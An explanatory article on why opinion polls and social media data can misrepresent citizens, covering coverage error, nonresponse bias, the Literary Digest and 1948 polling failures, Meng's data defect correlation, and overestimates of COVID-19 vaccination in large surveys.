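# Do polls and social media capture the views of all citizens? Sampling bias, nonresponse and representativeness in opinion measurement

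## What would it take for a poll to represent all citizens?

An opinion poll estimates what a large population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. Newspapers, parties, governments and researchers use polls to learn how people intend to vote, whether they approve of a president, and what they want done about taxes or wars. Modern polling began in the United States in the 1930s, when George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley started questioning samples of Americans and publishing the results as the opinion of the nation. More recently, researchers and journalists have tried to infer public opinion from social media posts.

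A poll records only people whom the pollster could reach and who agreed to answer, and a social media platform records only people who chose to post. If those people differ from everyone else in their opinion on an issue, the measured opinion will differ from that of all citizens.

### From the population to the published figure

Suppose a newspaper wants to know what share of adult US citizens support a new law. Those citizens are the target population, the people the poll is meant to describe. The newspaper has no complete list of them, so it needs a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure for drawing people, such as postal addresses or a file of registered voters. The first possible error is coverage error, which occurs when the frame misses some of the target population. For example, a citizen who sleeps in a car has no address on the list, so the poll cannot include them.

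The next step is selection. Suppose the newspaper draws 3,300 addresses at random and writes to one adult at each. This gives it a probability sample, in which every member of the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The error at this step is sampling error, which arises because chance determines which addresses are drawn, and another 3,300 would have given a slightly different answer.

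Most of the people selected will not reply. The response rate is the share of eligible sampled people who complete the survey, and in most countries it has fallen considerably. A low rate distorts the results only when answering is related to the opinion being measured, which produces a systematic error called nonresponse bias. Suppose the public is evenly split on the law, but 36% of its supporters answer and only 24% of its opponents do. The newspaper then gets replies from 594 supporters and 396 opponents, so its poll shows 60% support when the true figure is 50%.

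Last, the newspaper turns the answers into a figure. Respondents may misread the question or answer less than truthfully. The newspaper will probably also apply weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the target population. Poorly chosen weights can add more error.

Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the same steps in a real survey of US adults. The polling firm SSRS drew 19,860 addresses from the Postal Service's list, 1,391 of which turned out not to exist. It enclosed $2 in cash with the first letter, sent a paper questionnaire and $5 in cash to those who had not replied, and paid $10 for a completed survey. It heard nothing from 12,862 households. A total of 5,511 adults took part, nearly half of them on paper, for a response rate of 30%.

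The households had unequal chances of selection, which was acceptable because SSRS knew those chances and could correct for the imbalance afterwards. Mostly Hispanic neighborhoods with low levels of schooling held 1.4% of the addresses on the list but supplied 9.5% of the households drawn, because SSRS wanted enough respondents there.

### Why a thousand people can stand for millions

If the sampling frame included every citizen, the draw were random and everyone drawn answered truthfully, the only remaining error would come from chance. In a random draw, nothing about a person, including income, temperament or politics, affects how likely they are to be selected. The sample therefore tends to match the population on every trait at once, even traits the pollster never thought to measure. Lopsided samples are possible but rare, and their frequency can be calculated using probability theory.

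The margin of error expresses this. It is the range around an estimate that allows for the chance involved in random sampling and for no other error. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p holds an opinion, the usual 95% margin is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 respondents and a 50% share, p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. Its square root is 0.0158, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points either way. If a pollster repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

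The formula for the margin of error does not include the size of the country. A correction for population size matters only when the sample is a large share of the population. For 1,000 people from a town of 10,000, it reduces the margin from 3.1 points to 2.9, while for 1,000 from a population of many millions it makes almost no difference. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

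The margin of error for a lead, which is one side's percentage minus the other's, is about twice the margin for either percentage alone. In a two-way race, each point one candidate gains by chance is a point the other loses, so the gap changes by two. A 52–48 result among 1,000 people is a 4-point lead with a margin of about 6.2 points.

Real surveys are somewhat less precise than the simple formula implies. For a survey of 5,511 respondents, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.3 points, but Pew Research Center reports 1.8 because unequal chances of selection and weighting reduced the survey's precision to that of a simple random sample of 2,994. Even the larger margin covers only random sampling error. *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), offers the rule of thumb that a poll's true potential for error is about twice its reported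 margin.

### Citizens, adults and voters

Few polls cover all citizens. A poll of all adults in a country includes noncitizens and omits citizens under 18. A poll of registered voters also leaves out citizens who haven't registered. A poll of people who will vote covers a still smaller group, and nobody can list its members in advance. The pollster therefore needs a likely-voter model, which is a rule or statistical model for predicting which respondents will vote or how likely each is to vote. Two sound polls taken on the same day can get different results because they cover different groups of people.

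Early polls show how much it can matter which population a poll is designed to represent. Gallup wanted to predict elections, so he built his samples to resemble the people who usually voted, but newspapers presented such polls as the voice of the American people. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s* (Berinsky, Powell et al., 2011) compares a Gallup poll of December 1940 with that year's census. Women were half of the adult population but 33% of the sample. African Americans were 9% of the population and 3% of the sample, and Southerners were 25% of the population and 12% of the sample.

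When Berinsky and colleagues reweighted the old polls to match the census, the share of Americans calling themselves Democrats rose by an average of 4%, because Gallup had interviewed too few Southerners, who leaned Democratic. Support for the military draft barely changed in the same polls. Southerners tended to favor intervention, but Gallup had also interviewed too few women, who tended to oppose it, so the two errors canceled out.

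Modern surveys no longer leave out such groups by design, but some people still have little or no chance of taking part. Pew Research Center weights its survey to adults outside institutions, which excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. It samples from occupied residential addresses in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so it cannot reach people without a fixed address, or citizens who live abroad or in Puerto Rico. It offers the questionnaire only in English and Spanish. Leaving these people out has little effect on the results when they think much like everyone else, but it could distort them considerably on questions such as prison conditions or housing.

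### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, ran the most famous polls of its day. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, trace them from a five-state postal survey in 1916 to nationwide polls from 1924 on. The magazine correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election through 1932.

In 1936, when the Republican Alf Landon challenged President Franklin Roosevelt, the *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million postcard ballots. It took some names from club rosters, city directories and voter rolls, but most from telephone books and car registrations. According to Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*, a statistics exercise, 2,376,523 ballots came back, or about 24%. The magazine's final report, which the website History Matters reproduces, gave Landon 1,293,669 votes and Roosevelt 972,897.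 The editors called these figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted."

The *Literary Digest* poll gave Landon 54% and Roosevelt 41%, or 57% to 43% counting only the two main candidates. In a roundup of forecasts that week, *Time* listed the *Digest* as giving Landon 32 states and 370 of the 531 electoral votes. Roosevelt won with 61% of the popular vote to Landon's 36.5%, and Landon took eight electoral votes. The *Digest* went out of business within two years.

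There had been warnings in earlier elections. Chance and colleagues found that the 1928 poll overstated the Republican share in every state, but the Republican won easily, so the poll still picked the winner. In 1932 the editors noticed that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were returning their ballots, and they correctly moved both states to Roosevelt. In 1936 they saw the same pattern but decided to leave both states with Landon.

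According to the popular explanation, the 1936 Literary Digest poll failed because its mailing list favored people with telephones and cars, who were well off during the Depression, and well-off people voted Republican. The failure would then be a plain case of coverage error. *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) traces this explanation to Gallup and his fellow pollsters, who were promoting a new method of selecting people. Textbooks repeated it for decades.

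The evidence against it comes from a May 1937 poll in which Gallup's own firm asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it in. The political scientist Peverill Squire analyzed the answers in 1988 and found that 61% of people with a telephone or a car had backed Roosevelt. He concluded that the *Digest* would have named the right winner if everyone on its list had replied. He still judged the list the larger problem, attributing 11 points of the error to it and 7 to nonresponse.

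Lusinchi reanalyzed the same poll and objected that Squire had not corrected its data. About 64% of those who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, against a true rate of 24%, so the data greatly overrepresented people who responded. After correcting for this, Lusinchi estimated that Roosevelt had the support of 56.6% of everyone on the list, counting only the two main candidates. His support was 42.9% among people who returned the ballot and 60.9% among those who did not. Roosevelt's actual share was 62.5%, so the list accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error (62.5 − 56.6) and nonresponse for 13.7 (56.6 − 42.9).

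The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people's memories six months after the election, in a poll that was not a random sample. Lusinchi also had no independent figure for how the nonrespondents had voted, and corrected their answers by the factors that fitted the respondents. Without that correction, Roosevelt's support on the full list would be about 60.6%, and nonresponse would account for nearly all of the error. But Squire and Lusinchi agree that the full list favored Roosevelt, and other evidence supports this. In Chicago and in Scranton and Allentown, Pennsylvania, the *Digest* had mailed ballots to between a third and all of the registered voters, without relying on lists of telephone or car owners. Landon led in those returns too, and in Chicago only one voter in five had replied.

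So the list did lean Republican, but the larger trouble was that Landon's supporters were keener to answer. Lusinchi reads their replies as a protest against Roosevelt's New Deal. They returned more ballots whatever they owned:

| Owned | Number of people | Roosevelt supporters who returned the ballot | Landon supporters who returned the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and telephone | 475 | 16.9% | 34.5% |
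| Car only | 134 | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Telephone only | 79 | 22.8% | 30.3% |
| Neither | 77 | 24.5% | 40.5% |

All four gaps run in the same direction, but only the one in the first row is too large to attribute to chance, because the other groups are small. This pattern limits what a pollster can correct. If the editors had weighted their ballots so that car and telephone owners counted for no more than their true share of voters, Landon's supporters would still have been overrepresented within each group.

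Statisticians call nonresponse ignorable if it is unrelated to the opinion being measured once the pollster accounts for the variables used in weighting. This is the case when young people answer less often, but those who do answer hold the same views as those who don't. If nonresponse is still related to the opinion after that adjustment, it is nonignorable, as it was among the *Digest*'s car and telephone owners.

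### Quota sampling and the election of 1948

Gallup, Roper and Crossley all correctly predicted Roosevelt's win in 1936, with far fewer respondents than the *Digest*. They used quota sampling, in which the office told each interviewer how many men and women, young and old, richer and poorer people to question, and the interviewer chose the individuals. According to Igo's *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (2006), Gallup trained some 1,100 interviewers by mail. They guessed a person's income from the neighborhood, the clothes or the refrigerator. Because they were middle class and reluctant to approach the poorest people, the polls consistently leaned toward white-collar and Republican opinion. There was no quota for education. Berinsky and colleagues report that about 11% of Americans had been to college in 1940, compared with almost 30% of a typical Gallup sample.

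A quota sample can match the population on sex and age and still be unrepresentative in other ways. The margin-of-error formula does not apply because nobody knows each person's chance of selection. These problems were easy to miss in 1936, when Gallup gave Roosevelt 55.7% of the two-party vote, 6.8 points too low, but won praise because the race was not close.

Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* compares the final forecasts with the result. Crossley had the Republican Thomas Dewey ahead of President Harry Truman by 50% to 45%, Gallup by 50% to 44% and Roper by 53% to 38%. Truman won 50% to 45%. Gallup's error was smaller than in 1936, as Lusinchi points out in a later article on the episode, but the race was closer, and this time the error put the wrong candidate ahead.

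Quotas may not fully explain why the polls failed in 1948. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, writes in *It's All About The Sample* that the pollsters also thought campaigns changed few minds and stopped interviewing two weeks before the vote. Even a perfect sample interviewed that early would have missed a late swing to Truman, so 1948 is weaker evidence against quotas than its fame suggests. Frankovic reports that the Social Science Research Council's review panel recommended an end to quotas. Lusinchi, however, argues that the panel played down the dispute over sampling because social scientists were seeking a place in the new National Science Foundation and did not want to air their disagreements.

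Support for random selection had already been growing among government statisticians and academics before the election, and American pollsters moved toward it afterwards. It kept interviewers from choosing whom to interview, provided that they followed the rules. In the 2004 presidential election, according to Frankovic, exit-poll interviewers were supposed to approach every second, third or tenth voter leaving the polling place. Many instead approached whoever was convenient, often people like themselves, and the exit poll missed the vote count by more than six points.

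## Why can a huge sample be less accurate than a small one?

The margin-of-error formula assumes a random draw, so it cannot explain why the *Literary Digest*'s 2.4 million ballots gave a worse forecast than far smaller polls. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) derives a formula for the error of any sample, random or not, as the product of three factors.

### Meng's identity

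Suppose each person in a population of N people either holds an opinion or doesn't. For each person, G is 1 if they hold the opinion and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the data include their answer and 0 otherwise. If the data include n answers, the average of R across the population is f = n/N, the fraction of the population recorded.

The share of the sample holding the opinion is the number of recorded people who hold it, divided by the number of recorded people. Dividing both numbers by N turns them into averages over the whole population:

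sample share = average of (R × G) / average of R

The true share is the average of G. Subtracting it gives the error:

error = [average of (R × G) − average of R × average of G] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of G, the error becomes ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f. Since f is n/N, this simplifies to:

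error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, called the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being recorded in the data and holding the opinion measured. It is positive when people who hold the opinion are more likely to be in the data and negative when they are less likely. The second factor depends on how much of the population is missing and reaches zero only when the data include everyone. The third measures how divided people are, from zero when everyone agrees to 0.5 when the public splits evenly.

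For example, the 3,300 people drawn for the newspaper poll imagined earlier can be treated as the population. The public was evenly split, 990 of the 3,300 replied, and the poll was 10 points too high. The second factor is √(2,310/990), or 1.53, and the third is 0.5, so ρ must be 0.10/(1.53 × 0.5), or about 0.13.

Researchers can calculate ρ only when an election or an official count gives the true share. They can't calculate it from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has an R of 1.

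In a simple random sample, the typical size of ρ is 1/√(N − 1), so the identity gives an error of about σ/√n, the quantity behind the usual margin of error. N cancels out, which is why the size of the country doesn't matter for a random sample. When people choose whether to take part, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows, so N no longer cancels. The error is then ρ × √(N − 1) times the typical error of a random sample of the same size. Meng calls this dependence on N the law of large populations.

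### What 2.3 million respondents are worth

The identity also yields the bias-adjusted effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected error as the data at hand. A random sample of m people, if m is a small part of the population, has an expected squared error of σ²/m. The squared error of the actual data is ρ² × ((N − n)/n) × σ². Setting the two equal and canceling σ² gives:

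effective sample size = n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

Dividing σ² by the squared error gives the same number, so the effective sample size is another way of expressing how wrong an estimate is.

Meng applies this to the 2016 presidential election. About 231.6 million Americans were eligible to vote, and Meng guesses that all the polls from the final weeks combined might have reached 1% of them, or 2.3 million people. Suppose the data defect correlation for supporting Donald Trump was −0.005. Then (N − n)/n is 99, and the effective sample size is 1/(99 × 0.000025), or about 400. If half the public supported Trump, the error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 points. The usual margin-of-error formula would give 0.06 points.

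Here, a correlation of just −0.005 means that 9.5 of every 1,000 Trump supporters answered, compared with 10.5 of every 1,000 other people. Trump therefore gets 47.5% of the sample instead of 50%.

Collecting more biased data makes the reported range less likely to include the truth. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With a constant bias of 2.5 points and 400 respondents, the usual 95% range would still include the true share about 83% of the time, because it is wide. With 10,000 respondents, the range would be much narrower and would include the true share only about 0.1% of the time.

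The value of −0.005 comes from a large online survey, the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study. Meng took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters and compared their unweighted answers with the election results in each state. The correlations for Trump centered near −0.005 and those for Hillary Clinton near zero.

Applying that value to a pool of 2.3 million people is a large extrapolation, because the correlation depends on the size of the sample as well as on people's behavior. If Trump supporters are always 10% less willing to answer than others, the bias stays the same however many people pollsters reach, but ρ grows in magnitude as the fraction recorded increases. The confirmed voters in the survey were about one in 3,800 of all voters. At that fraction, a correlation of −0.005 means an error of roughly 15 points, and a sample with that much bias is only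 about as accurate as a random sample of 10 people, however large it is. The figure of 400 is best read as an illustration of how much a tiny correlation can reduce a sample's accuracy.

A very large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a survey that draws 1% at random and gets answers from 60% of those drawn. The records give the smaller error unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. If the records cover only half the population, the limit falls to about 13 times.

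### Three surveys of vaccination

Researchers can seldom check an opinion survey against a true figure, but they could check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose. The ranges in the last column allow for a 5% error in the CDC's count.

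| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | Main weighting variables | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Random invitations to active Facebook users | Age, gender, state, other attributes known to Facebook | +17 points (14 to 20) |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to random households with known contact details | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | +14 points (11 to 17) |
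| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by mail from random addresses | Age, gender, race, education, region, income, party | +4 points (1 to 7) |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure, and its 95% ranges included that figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be expected to have the same error, fell below 10 in April. In May, its error was 17 percentage points, or 0.17. The variance (σ²) of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25, so the effective sample size that month was at most 0.25/0.17², or about 9.

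Education and race explain part of the difference. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of US adults but 21% of Delphi–Facebook's weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. The survey did not weight on education or race. Household Pulse weighted on both but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Within the groups it used for weighting, vaccinated people must have been more likely to take part, unless some respondents answered inaccurately.

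Bradley and colleagues tested two of Axios–Ipsos's advantages on a March wave of 995 people. First they weighted it only on age and gender, as a rough imitation of the Facebook survey. This raised the estimate by one point, to 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high. Next they removed the 21 panelists who had no home internet and took part on tablets from Ipsos, which raised the estimate by half a point. Neither advantage explains much of the gap, so most of it probably came from who was invited and who agreed to answer.

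Household Pulse could not contact the roughly 19% of households for which the Census Bureau had no cell phone number or email address. Both large surveys may also have underrepresented rural residents and Republicans. Neither survey asked about party or weighted on geography below the state level, so these two explanations remain untested.

A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them also missed the CDC figure.

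The study describes small biases as "compounded" in larger samples. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to this wording in a blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021). He argued that bias persists but does not increase as a sample grows, and that smaller versions of the two large surveys would have been just as biased. Kuriwaki agreed and explained that bias makes up more of the total error in a larger sample because the error due to chance shrinks.

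### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to an early version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination but object to judging it by that estimate, because they had designed it to detect sudden local rises in symptoms and to compare places. *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, an article describing the project, also concedes that smaller, more carefully constructed surveys would probably give more accurate estimates.

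Their strongest evidence concerns the ranking of states by vaccination rate. In late March the survey's ranking agreed only weakly with the CDC's, but the true rates were then so close together that the states were hard to rank even with a good survey. In simulations, it took a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking. By early May the rank correlation had reached 0.8, where 1 means an identical order, and by summer it took a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 to match the survey. The point is valid, because an effective sample size below 10 applies to the national percentage and is a poor guide to how well the survey ranked states. Even so, 20,000 is less than a tenth of the 250,000 people who answered each week.

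Reinhart and Tibshirani also argue that the data defect correlation can rise even when people's willingness to respond stays the same. Their example has two equally large groups. People in the first group are twice as likely to be vaccinated as those in the second and four times as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the first group is vaccinated, the true overall rate is 15% and the survey shows 18%. When 80% is vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the survey shows 72%. The error grows from 3 percentage points to 12, and the correlation rises too. The published version of the study acknowledges that this can happen.

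The same example weakens the claim that such a survey measures trends well. The true rate rose by 45 points and the survey's by 54, so a constant difference in willingness to answer exaggerated the change by a fifth. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overstated the rise in vaccination that spring. *Unrepresentative big surveys* also reports that both surveys leveled off from late July while the CDC's count kept climbing. This second comparison is less certain because the CDC was reportedly counting too many first doses, and an overcount that grew during the autumn would explain some of the divergence.

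Later work on the same Facebook project supports a position between the two. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined the project's Indian survey, which had about 25,000 respondents a week. The survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of 2 people (its effective sample size). Of its respondents, 84% were men and 74% had been to college, whereas 13% of Indian adults had. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week overestimated vaccination by 14 points. The Facebook data had larger effective sample sizes for estimates of changes over time, or of differences between women and men in the United States, than for the overall rate. If two estimates have similar biases, those biases partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

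The remaining objection is that the identity assumes people answer truthfully and accurately, as Meng also states. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfect random sample questioned by an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The data defect correlation calculated from the resulting error would be large, even though selection did not cause the error.

Question wording may also have affected the 2021 vaccine surveys, though to a lesser degree. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Unvaccinated people who knew someone vaccinated could therefore truthfully say yes. No one tested both wordings on the same sample, so we don't know how much the difference mattered. The objection is sound, but it concerns the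 cause of the errors, and the two large surveys were still far from the CDC's count.

### The 2024 election

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's analysis for the race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The data came from 60,000 adults questioned by the Cooperative Election Study, the survey Meng had used under an earlier name. Respondents belong to a panel that people choose to join, run by the polling firm YouGov. To make the sample resemble the country, the study fills each place by drawing a person from a large Census Bureau survey and picking the most similar panelist.

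Chooi used this matched sample without weights. The study's final weights use the election result, so applying them would have removed much of the error being measured. But leaving them out omits the demographic adjustments that a pollster could have made before the election. The errors below therefore describe raw data and are probably larger than those of a finished poll. Each is a typical error across the states, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

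| | All respondents | Likely or confirmed voters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for Trump | 13 points | 11 to 12 points |
| Typical error for Harris | 5 points | 6 to 7 points |
| Data defect correlation for Trump | −0.0044 | −0.0030 |
| Data defect correlation for Harris | About 0 | +0.0013 |

Comparing all respondents with the votes cast could inflate the defect, because some respondents did not vote. The correlation for Trump is nearly 50% larger among all respondents than among voters. But the error itself barely changes, so most of Trump's shortfall remains when the comparison is limited to voters. The correlation is smaller among voters because they are only some of the respondents, and for a given error the identity produces a smaller correlation in a smaller sample.

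Including all respondents hides an excess of Harris supporters that appears only among voters. About 13% of respondents chose another candidate, said they would not vote or were unsure, which lowered both candidates' shares and, for Harris, offset the excess. Undecided respondents cannot explain Trump's shortfall. Chooi counted all 2,999 of them, out of 50,396 people asked for their preference, as Trump supporters and found that Trump's share was still too low across the states.

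Chooi also reports effective sample sizes for each state, based on all respondents. They range from 12 in Vermont to 27 in West Virginia, and the 4,222 respondents in Texas have an effective sample size of 19. These figures match those calculated by using the average correlation of −0.0044 for every state, so they reflect the fraction of each state's voters in the sample, not how wrong the survey was there. In the largest states, the effective sample size is more than 99% smaller than the actual sample size because the actual samples are larger.

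For the same reason, the law of large populations does not mean that the survey missed by more points in big states. The survey recorded a similar fraction of voters in every state, so big states had bigger samples and smaller expected errors from chance. A similar bias therefore looked larger there relative to the expected error. Errors in estimating Trump's support followed this pattern among all respondents and likely voters, but not clearly among confirmed voters.

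Chooi then tried to correct the 2024 data using only information available before the election. The method uses the identity to predict the error from 2016's average data defect correlation and state turnout rates, then subtracts that error. This reduced the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. It worked because Trump's supporters were underrepresented to a similar degree in both years, which no pollster could have confirmed before the votes were counted.

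## Who does not answer polls, and when does their absence matter?

Most people selected for a modern poll never answer it, so even a randomly drawn sample ends up partly self-selected. How much this distorts the result depends on who doesn't respond and what the questions are about.

### The fall in response rates

Pew Research Center's telephone polls had a response rate of 36% in 1997. According to *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019), a short summary of Pew's figures, the rate was 28% in 2001 and 21% in 2006. It held at 9% from 2012 to 2016, then fell to 7% in 2017 and 6% in 2018.

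Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) attributes the decline partly to automated telemarketing calls, which had reached an estimated 3.4 billion a month. A pollster's call comes from an unfamiliar number, so people easily mistake it for telemarketing. Phone software sometimes flags pollsters' calls as spam, and has even flagged calls made for the CDC.

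People also refuse more often once an interviewer has reached them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Amnon Cavari discussed research he did with Guy Freedman, which found that refusals were the main cause of the decline. This matters for bias because someone who hangs up on hearing that a survey is about politics may well care less about politics than someone who stays on the line, whereas blocking unknown callers reveals little about a person's politics.

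Response rates now appear to be lower still. Morris (2026), in *Non-voters lean Democratic again*, puts the 30% response rate of Pew's postal survey at 20 to 30 times that of a typical poll, which implies a typical rate of 1% to 1.5%. A telephone and text-message poll from January 2026 had a slightly higher rate, according to a methodology note reposted by a forum user called Postimo. Its interviewers made more than 188,000 calls or texts to more than 86,000 registered voters and completed 1,625 interviews, or about 1.9% of the voters they tried.

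Postal surveys get far more people to answer, but they are slow. Pew Research Center took from January 30 to June 18, 2026 to collect its answers, which is too long for a poll meant to track a campaign.

Many pollsters therefore recruit a panel, a standing group of people who agree to take surveys regularly. A panel can have two very different response rates. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its American Trends Panel reports that 3,507 of the 4,046 panelists invited to a March 2026 survey took part, a response rate of 87%. But most people whom Pew tried to recruit never became panelists, or have since left. Of every 1,000 people originally sampled, about 120 answered the recruitment survey, 89 agreed to join, 36 were still active in March and 31 answered the March survey. The cumulative response rate, which counts the losses at every stage, was 3%.

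AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for another panel, AmeriSpeak. This figure multiplies a 24.9% recruitment rate by a 29.7% completion rate, without separately accounting for people who joined and later left. Pew's rate would be 7.7% if calculated the same way, so the two panels may differ less than their published rates suggest.

Low response rates also affect official statistics. In October 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates because the response rate of its Labour Force Survey had fallen to about 17%. For several months it relied on tax and benefit records instead, which left the Bank of England less certain about the labor market when it set interest rates. Part of the problem was that estimates based on fewer answers vary more from month to month. A larger sample can fix this variation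 but not nonresponse bias.

### How a small difference in willingness becomes a large error

Meng's identity describes a finished poll, in which each person either is or isn't in the data. Before the poll, each person has some chance p of answering if drawn. With G again equal to 1 for people who hold the opinion and 0 for the rest, the bias in a large sample is approximately:

nonresponse bias = covariance of p and G / average of p

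As before, the covariance is the average of the product, p × G, minus the product of the two averages.

Suppose an electorate is tied, and 2.1% of one candidate's supporters answer a poll but only 1.9% of the other's do. The average response probability, p, is 2.0%. If G is 1 for the first candidate's supporters and 0 for the other's, the average of p × G is half of 2.1%, or 1.05%, and the product of the averages is 2.0% × 0.5, or 1.00%. The covariance is the difference, 0.05%, and dividing it by 2.0% gives 0.025, so the poll overstates the first candidate's share by 2.5 percentage points. It shows a 5-point lead, 52.5% to 47.5%.

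If the pollster tried to reach 100,000 voters, 1,050 supporters of one candidate and 950 supporters of the other would answer. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error for the lead is about 4.4 points, so the false 5-point lead would look statistically significant.

The ratio between the two response rates determines the error. Rates of 63% and 57% have the same ratio as 2.1% and 1.9%, so they would also produce a false 5-point lead. But a gap of 0.2 points matters much less when most people answer. With rates of 60.1% and 59.9%, the false lead would be under 0.2 points.

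For the same reason, a low response rate increases the possible bias, even when there is no actual bias. If 60% of people answer and half of them support a law, true support must be between 30% and 70%, depending on what the other 40% think. If only 2% answer and half of them support it, true support could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

The bias also equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who did not. For the *Literary Digest* poll, 76% times Lusinchi's 18-point difference gives the 13.7 points of error from nonresponse.

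### Does a higher response rate make a poll more accurate?

The absence of nonrespondents often makes little difference. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, combined 59 studies that had information about nonrespondents, from sources such as administrative records or follow-up interviews. They found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of its bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, where the response rate was the same. This can happen because the covariance in the formula depends on the opinion being measured.

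Pew Research Center found similar evidence when it tested its own telephone polls. Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* describes how a survey with a 9% response rate gave broadly similar results to one in which extra effort had raised the rate to 22%.

Keeter, Hatley and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2016 data in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*. On 13 questions about demographics, lifestyle and health, the polls differed from large federal surveys by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 2.8 in 2012. The share of Americans calling themselves Democrats or Republicans was on average within about 1.5 points of the share in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey that interviews people in person.

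The same polls did much worse on other questions. The benchmark figures below come from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, which had an 87% response rate.

| | Telephone polls | Benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with neighbors on a local problem | 46% | 8% | +38 points |
| Contacted a public official in the past year | 25% | 10% | +15 points |
| Took part in a civic or service association | 15% | 6% | +9 points |
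| Registered to vote (2014) | 70% | 63% | +7 points |
| Votes in all or almost all local elections | 37% | 32% | +5 points |

The overestimate of voter registration was about as large in 2014 as in 1996, although the response rate had fallen from 37% to 9%.

The benchmarks in these tests are themselves surveys, so people who refuse every survey are missing from both sides of the comparison. Most of the surveys that Groves and Peytcheva examined also had far higher response rates than today's polls. Evidence that a survey with a 9% response rate can match one with a 22% rate doesn't show that a survey with a 2% rate can match either.

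### Who is missing

Education makes one of the largest differences to who answers polls. Keeter and colleagues found that their unadjusted telephone samples had too many educated people but did not differ greatly from the adult population on any other major demographic trait. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* lists people without a four-year college degree, younger adults and people who don't use the internet among those less likely to answer surveys. The political scientist Josh Clinton told the Niskanen Center that in a set of 2020 polls, older people were more likely to cooperate with an interviewer, women slightly more likely and nonwhite people less likely.

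Pollsters can correct for these traits fairly easily because the Census Bureau publishes their true distribution. Two less visible traits, interest in public affairs and trust in other people, are harder to correct for.

The table above suggests that polls greatly overrepresent people who are active in their communities. But respondents may also exaggerate, or may have understood the questions differently in a telephone interview. Keeter and colleagues cite a study by Abraham, Helms and Presser that helps to separate these explanations. Among people who had all answered the Current Population Survey's questions on volunteering, it compared those who later completed a further survey with those who did not. The estimated rate of volunteering depended on who responded. Differences in the questions cannot explain this, because everyone had answered the same ones. Abraham and colleagues conclude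 that altruism plays an important part in the decision to take a survey.

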